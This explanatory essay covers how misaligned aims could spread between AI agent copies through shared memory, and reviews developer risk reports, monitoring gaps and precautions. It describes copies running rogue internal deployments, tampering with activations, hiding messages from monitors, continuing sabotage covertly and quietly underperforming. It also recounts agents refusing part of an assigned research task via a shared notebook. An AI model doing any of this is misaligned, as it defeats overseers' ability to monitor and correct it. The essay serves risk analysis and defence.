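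How separate memory drift is from training therefore depends on how often a company trains. If the weights are fixed between releases six months apart, a habit can stay in the memory store for a long time before it reaches the weights. If the weights are updated daily, like Agent-2's, the habit may reach them by the next morning. In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a commenter noted that because selection continues after release, anyone predicting an AI's motives has to specify when the prediction applies. An investigator also has to specify a time, and can examine the AI as it was then only if the company has kept dated copies of both the weights and the store.

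## How risk reports and evaluators treat change after deployment

AI developers publish risk reports and system cards to explain why they consider a new model safe enough to use. Much of the evidence comes from tests before release, when the model's copies have little or no shared history to read. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that such reports neglect the most plausible near-term route to "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which a model's copies deliberately work against their developer in most situations. On this route, a few copies become misaligned during deployment, and their aims then spread to the others.

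Redwood considers this route quite unlikely with current models, and the other routes less likely still. It expects that developers will soon be unable to rule out this route convincingly unless they improve their safeguards, and that the risk may even exceed the risk of such misalignment arising in training.

Redwood also considers channels other than notes. A copy might start a "rogue internal deployment", a group of copies running on the company's machines without permission. From there it could edit other copies' memory files and standing instructions. It could also tamper with the servers so that they add a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which can push a model towards a certain attitude. This tampering would leave the stored weights unchanged, and checking every note would not reveal it. A company investigating a sudden change in its copies would have to consider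 such tampering, even though it isn't memory drift.

### Why Anthropic judged the risk low

Section 5.5.3 of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers two kinds of information that copies of Claude Mythos Preview might share: unusual text that makes its readers misaligned, and complex plans that assign different steps to different copies. Anthropic used the model internally and released it to a small group of customers in April.

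In its example, a copy working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes across information that makes it misaligned and tries to win over other sessions. It could push code, send internal messages or ask a user to post something on social media. All of these channels carry text that automated monitors check or employees see during their work. The copy could try to encode its messages, but Anthropic had seen no sign of encoded reasoning during the model's training, and recent models struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor can't read.

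Anthropic concludes that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. It also expects the first attempt to go badly for the copy. The message might fail to spread but still attract attention, or spread and cause easily detected misbehaviour.

This argument is reasonable for long, strange messages but much weaker for short, ordinary ones, such as "Take AI welfare into account when you plan experiments", because a person or monitor who read that note would have little reason to question it. The section also doesn't address gradual drift, in which no copy is trying to spread anything. Anthropic limits the argument to attacks that take days and to damage it can repair.

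The company was less able to monitor messages between agents on the open internet. It considered that risk low because few customers had the model, a reason that would not apply to a widely released successor.

### A section that the verdict leaves out

Redwood largely agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the spread but criticizes Anthropic for not using it when assessing the overall risk. Anthropic first estimates whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether it would succeed. It then applies the answers to six pathways, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code and running a rogue internal deployment. Spread between copies isn't one of the six, and Redwood found no reference to it in the overall assessments.

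The omission matters because Anthropic's verdict relies heavily on records of pilot use by its own staff. The pilot probably included the kinds of opportunities a misaligned model would look for, so the records are good evidence about the copies in it. They are weaker evidence about copies that start work six months later and read what thousands of earlier copies have written. Anthropic acknowledges some remaining risk from changes in how it uses the model, such as a new software set-up that brings out behaviour nobody has seen. A growing memory store can change the copies' input just as much, even if nobody changes the software.

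Redwood suggests that Anthropic add the spread of aims as a separate pathway and discuss whether the model's motives will remain stable throughout deployment. The closest existing pathway is rogue internal deployment, for which Anthropic rated three of the four mitigating factors as weak and the fourth as moderate. Even a strong defence against rogue deployments would not prevent all spread, because an aim can also spread through an authorised notebook.

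The other developers' documents contained less. Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss of control in the system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind had written about "goal drift" elsewhere, and OpenAI's card contained more relevant evidence than the other two, for example on monitoring. Meta did better with Muse Spark by combining its evidence into an overall judgement on loss of control, but it didn't mention spread between copies. Redwood read one main document per company, so its findings concern what the companies published with those models, and they may have done more internally.

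### The reports that followed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, already had a section with the same title as the Mythos section. The topic was therefore not added only for Mythos, but it was still missing from the list of pathways.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new report covering Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the eight pathways in the new report. The two additions concern harm at other AI developers and in governments, so spread between copies still has no pathway of its own.

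The August report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. This definition suits memory drift because a model can then be aligned when it reads one note and misaligned when it reads another, even though its weights haven't changed.

Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears in a broad range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. It considers severe, undiscovered pervasive misalignment very unlikely, largely because training and tests should reveal it. But a context-dependent problem could pass the tests because it is rare, then spread through shared memory and become pervasive after the tests have ended. Anthropic is also less confident that it could limit the harm from pervasive misalignment than from the context-dependent kind.

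The August report covers events up to July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show how developers assessed spread for those models. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident included agents adopting goals from one another, but Redwood wants companies to assess that mechanism before an incident happens.

### Does a clean record help?

A developer might argue that its earlier deployments showed no spread, and that the next model is only somewhat more capable and will do similar work. Redwood considers this somewhat reasonable if the earlier deployments resemble the next one. But the abilities that would make spread possible, such as planning, hacking and stealth, improve from model to model. A developer that justifies each slightly more capable model by the lack of spread in the last one could eventually deploy a model for which the argument no longer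 holds.

Anthropic uses a similar argument about hidden goals in general, but gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was further ahead of its predecessor than usual. A company also has few deployments to learn from. If spread occurred in one in five deployments on average, five in a row would still be free of it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

There is also now at least one recorded incident. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recounts an experiment from the August report in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. Their task was to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent accepted that this was legitimate research but worried that it was improving ways to get past safety monitoring. It decided to polish existing techniques and stop looking for new ones, and wrote this decision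 in the notebook. Later agents did the same. After three days, a person noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread.

This is much milder than the event Redwood fears. The agent acted on a scruple that its developer might have wanted it to have in other circumstances, and it left its reasons where people could read them. But nobody had planted the idea, and a disposition the researchers didn't want seems to have spread from one copy to others through the shared notebook. Some of the later agents might have refused anyway, because they had the same weights and task, and a control group without the notebook would have shown how many.

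### Would anyone notice the first attempts?

The notebook case somewhat supports the argument that people would notice early attempts, because someone did notice. But the automated scores stayed normal throughout, and no alarm went off. An agent that kept its reasons out of the notebook would have been harder to catch.

Anthropic makes a more general argument in the Mythos report. Suppose a model has $n$ good opportunities to attack and takes each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is

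$$np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The chance of exactly one attack is largest when $p = 1/n$, where it is about $1/e$, or 37%, for large $n$. Even at that rate, the chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice is about 63%. If it attacks at all, it will probably attack repeatedly, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. For example, if they catch 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all escape detection only about 3% of the time.

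Shared memory weakens the assumption of independence. Suppose that a first copy that gets past the monitors stores its method, and the next nine copies use the same gap. The chance that all ten evade detection is then close to 70%, the chance that the first one does. Anthropic allows for an exception where one attack changes the weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. A shared store makes something similar easy, because a copy can leave a note to tell others to wait.

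Redwood again replies that copies without a good opportunity may not try. It adds that copies with short-term, selfish aims may take more risks because they can't wait. The attempts a company catches may therefore come mostly from these copies and reveal little about copies that can wait. Blocking early attempts also doesn't guarantee that later ones will fail.

How much a company would notice depends on what it monitors. Anthropic's system can find very rare behaviour. It detected dishonesty about rule-breaking, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of Mythos Preview's outputs. According to the August report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, one monitor reads all outputs with extended reasoning from most internal users in the most common agent set-ups. But for some other internal traffic that appears to use tools, the monitors sample only 0.2%. If a note affected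 300 outputs in that traffic, the chance that a monitor would read even one of them is

$$1 - 0.998^{300} \approx 45\%.$$

The monitor must then detect the problem. A second filter removes most false alarms, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. Researchers review about 50 records a week by hand. Anthropic has since announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which should close part of the gap.

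Several failures still suggest caution. For eleven months, nobody noticed that a classifier for biological risks was inactive on conversations with contractors. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation, which the company noticed only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's incident. In its assessment of the resulting break-ins, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and that its first scan of the transcripts missed an incident. The argument from early attempts is therefore fairly good for clumsy behaviour in well-monitored channels, but poor for copies that quietly do a little less than they could.

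### Starting from a misaligned history

A continuation evaluation gives a model a history in which misconduct has already begun, then checks whether the model carries on, stops, or tells someone what happened. Most safety tests instead start with a clean history and check whether the model begins to misbehave.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, have built such evaluations. In a simple version, a model writes a transcript of an agent misbehaving. The researchers cut the transcript where the misconduct becomes visible, then let the model under test take the next step. AISI's alignment team has also built a longer version about research sabotage in a simulated codebase. It records whether the model continues the sabotage, whether its reasoning matches its actions, and whether it suspects that the situation is a test or that someone else wrote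 its history.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors in AISI's evaluation, mostly covertly. Yet Anthropic described it as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. A model can evidently be less likely than earlier ones to start misbehaving but more likely to continue once its context contains misconduct. The second tendency is at least as important for copies that share memory.

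A high continuation rate doesn't prove that a model has adopted an aim, because a model that treats the earlier steps as its own may only be playing a role. Researchers should also test the model with a clean history of the same length. A continuation test can help estimate the chance that a reader adopts the disposition ($a$ in the earlier formula for spread), but it doesn't measure how often affected copies leave notes.

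In September 2026, a research fellow working with AISI staff described a broader evaluation in which the misconduct can reach the model through six channels: its own history, a summary of earlier work, memory files, shared code, messages from other agents, and web pages. A bad memory entry might contain a long-term goal, a recommended method where none is clearly correct, or a false statement that the agent is in a test and must do badly. In shared code, several to-do items might each call for a small change to a monitor, such as switching it to a slightly weaker model. Each change would look routine, but together they would weaken oversight.

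The team's results were still preliminary. Frontier models sometimes continued misaligned actions, and the team had also seen models pass misaligned material to others. A model might do this without acting on the material, for example by including a bad instruction in a summary. Counting only the copies that misbehave would then underestimate how far the material had spread.

Realistic histories are hard to write, partly because models are getting better at recognising text inserted into their history. A model that recognises it may behave well only because it has done so. Simulations can also be far too short to reproduce months of selection among notes. At four million tasks a day, as in the earlier example, a simulation of 10,000 tasks would cover less than four minutes of the company's work.

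### What the precautions cost

Redwood discusses several precautions against spread. They differ in how much they reduce the usefulness of shared memory.

| Precaution | What it does | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text memory | Lets people and monitors read what the copies read | Little at present; later, the extra information that vector memory could carry |
| Separate stores | Limits how many copies one note can reach | Discoveries from other groups, and some joint work |
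| Periodic resets | Limit how long drift can accumulate | Useful notes, and the time to learn them again |
| Repeated audits | Test the copies with the memory they have now | Staff time and computing power |
| A reviewer that doesn't read the shared store | Keeps the notes from influencing the reviewer | Context that the reviewer may need, and extra computing power |

Keeping memory readable is the easiest of these today because the main products already store text. It could become harder if vector memory turns out to work much better, since a company that refused to use vector memory might fall behind its rivals. Text also isn't fully transparent, and Redwood thinks copies could quite easily hide signals in it.

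Separate stores can keep most of the time savings of shared memory. If the company with the build error divides its ten thousand copies among a hundred stores, and one copy in each solves the problem for the rest, the copies spend about 33 hours on the error in total, instead of the more than 3,300 they would spend if each solved it alone. Even a split into five equal stores could reduce $R$ in the earlier company-wide example from 2.5 to 0.5, which is low enough for the disposition to die out.

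Separating copies gives up much more when they would otherwise build on each other's discoveries. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. With Claude Opus 4.8, the group found 41 and the independent agents found 14. These figures exaggerate the benefit of sharing, because the groups used far more computing power and about half of the Mythos group's discoveries were in places that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. But a company that saw such results would be reluctant to separate its agents.

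How disruptive a reset is also depends on the work. Copies can relearn the build command in twenty minutes, but a research group might lose records of months of failed experiments that nobody wants to repeat. The company can keep the notes people have checked and erase the rest, but it then needs people to do the checking.

Repeated audits appeal to a company that wants to keep all the benefits of sharing, because they don't restrict the copies' memory. But the audit team may already be busy with the next model. Redwood also suggests watching for unusual patterns, such as a note that copies suddenly refer to much more often, and asking the model to look for signs of spread.

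Another copy of the same model can act as a reviewer without access to the shared memory. It hasn't read the notes that might have changed the other copies, but it also has no record that Priya approved deleting a test, so it may raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of four million daily tasks, people would have to check 40,000 cases a day. The company could show it the relevant notes, but that would expose it to the same influence.

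Redwood thinks that help from the model, repeated audits and a reviewer without the shared memory could together remove much of the risk while reducing performance only slightly. The notebook incident suggests that someone also has to read the shared memory. The agents' decision to stop looking for new techniques was in the notebook, and a reviewer who saw only their work would have found them improving known techniques, which was a normal part of their job.
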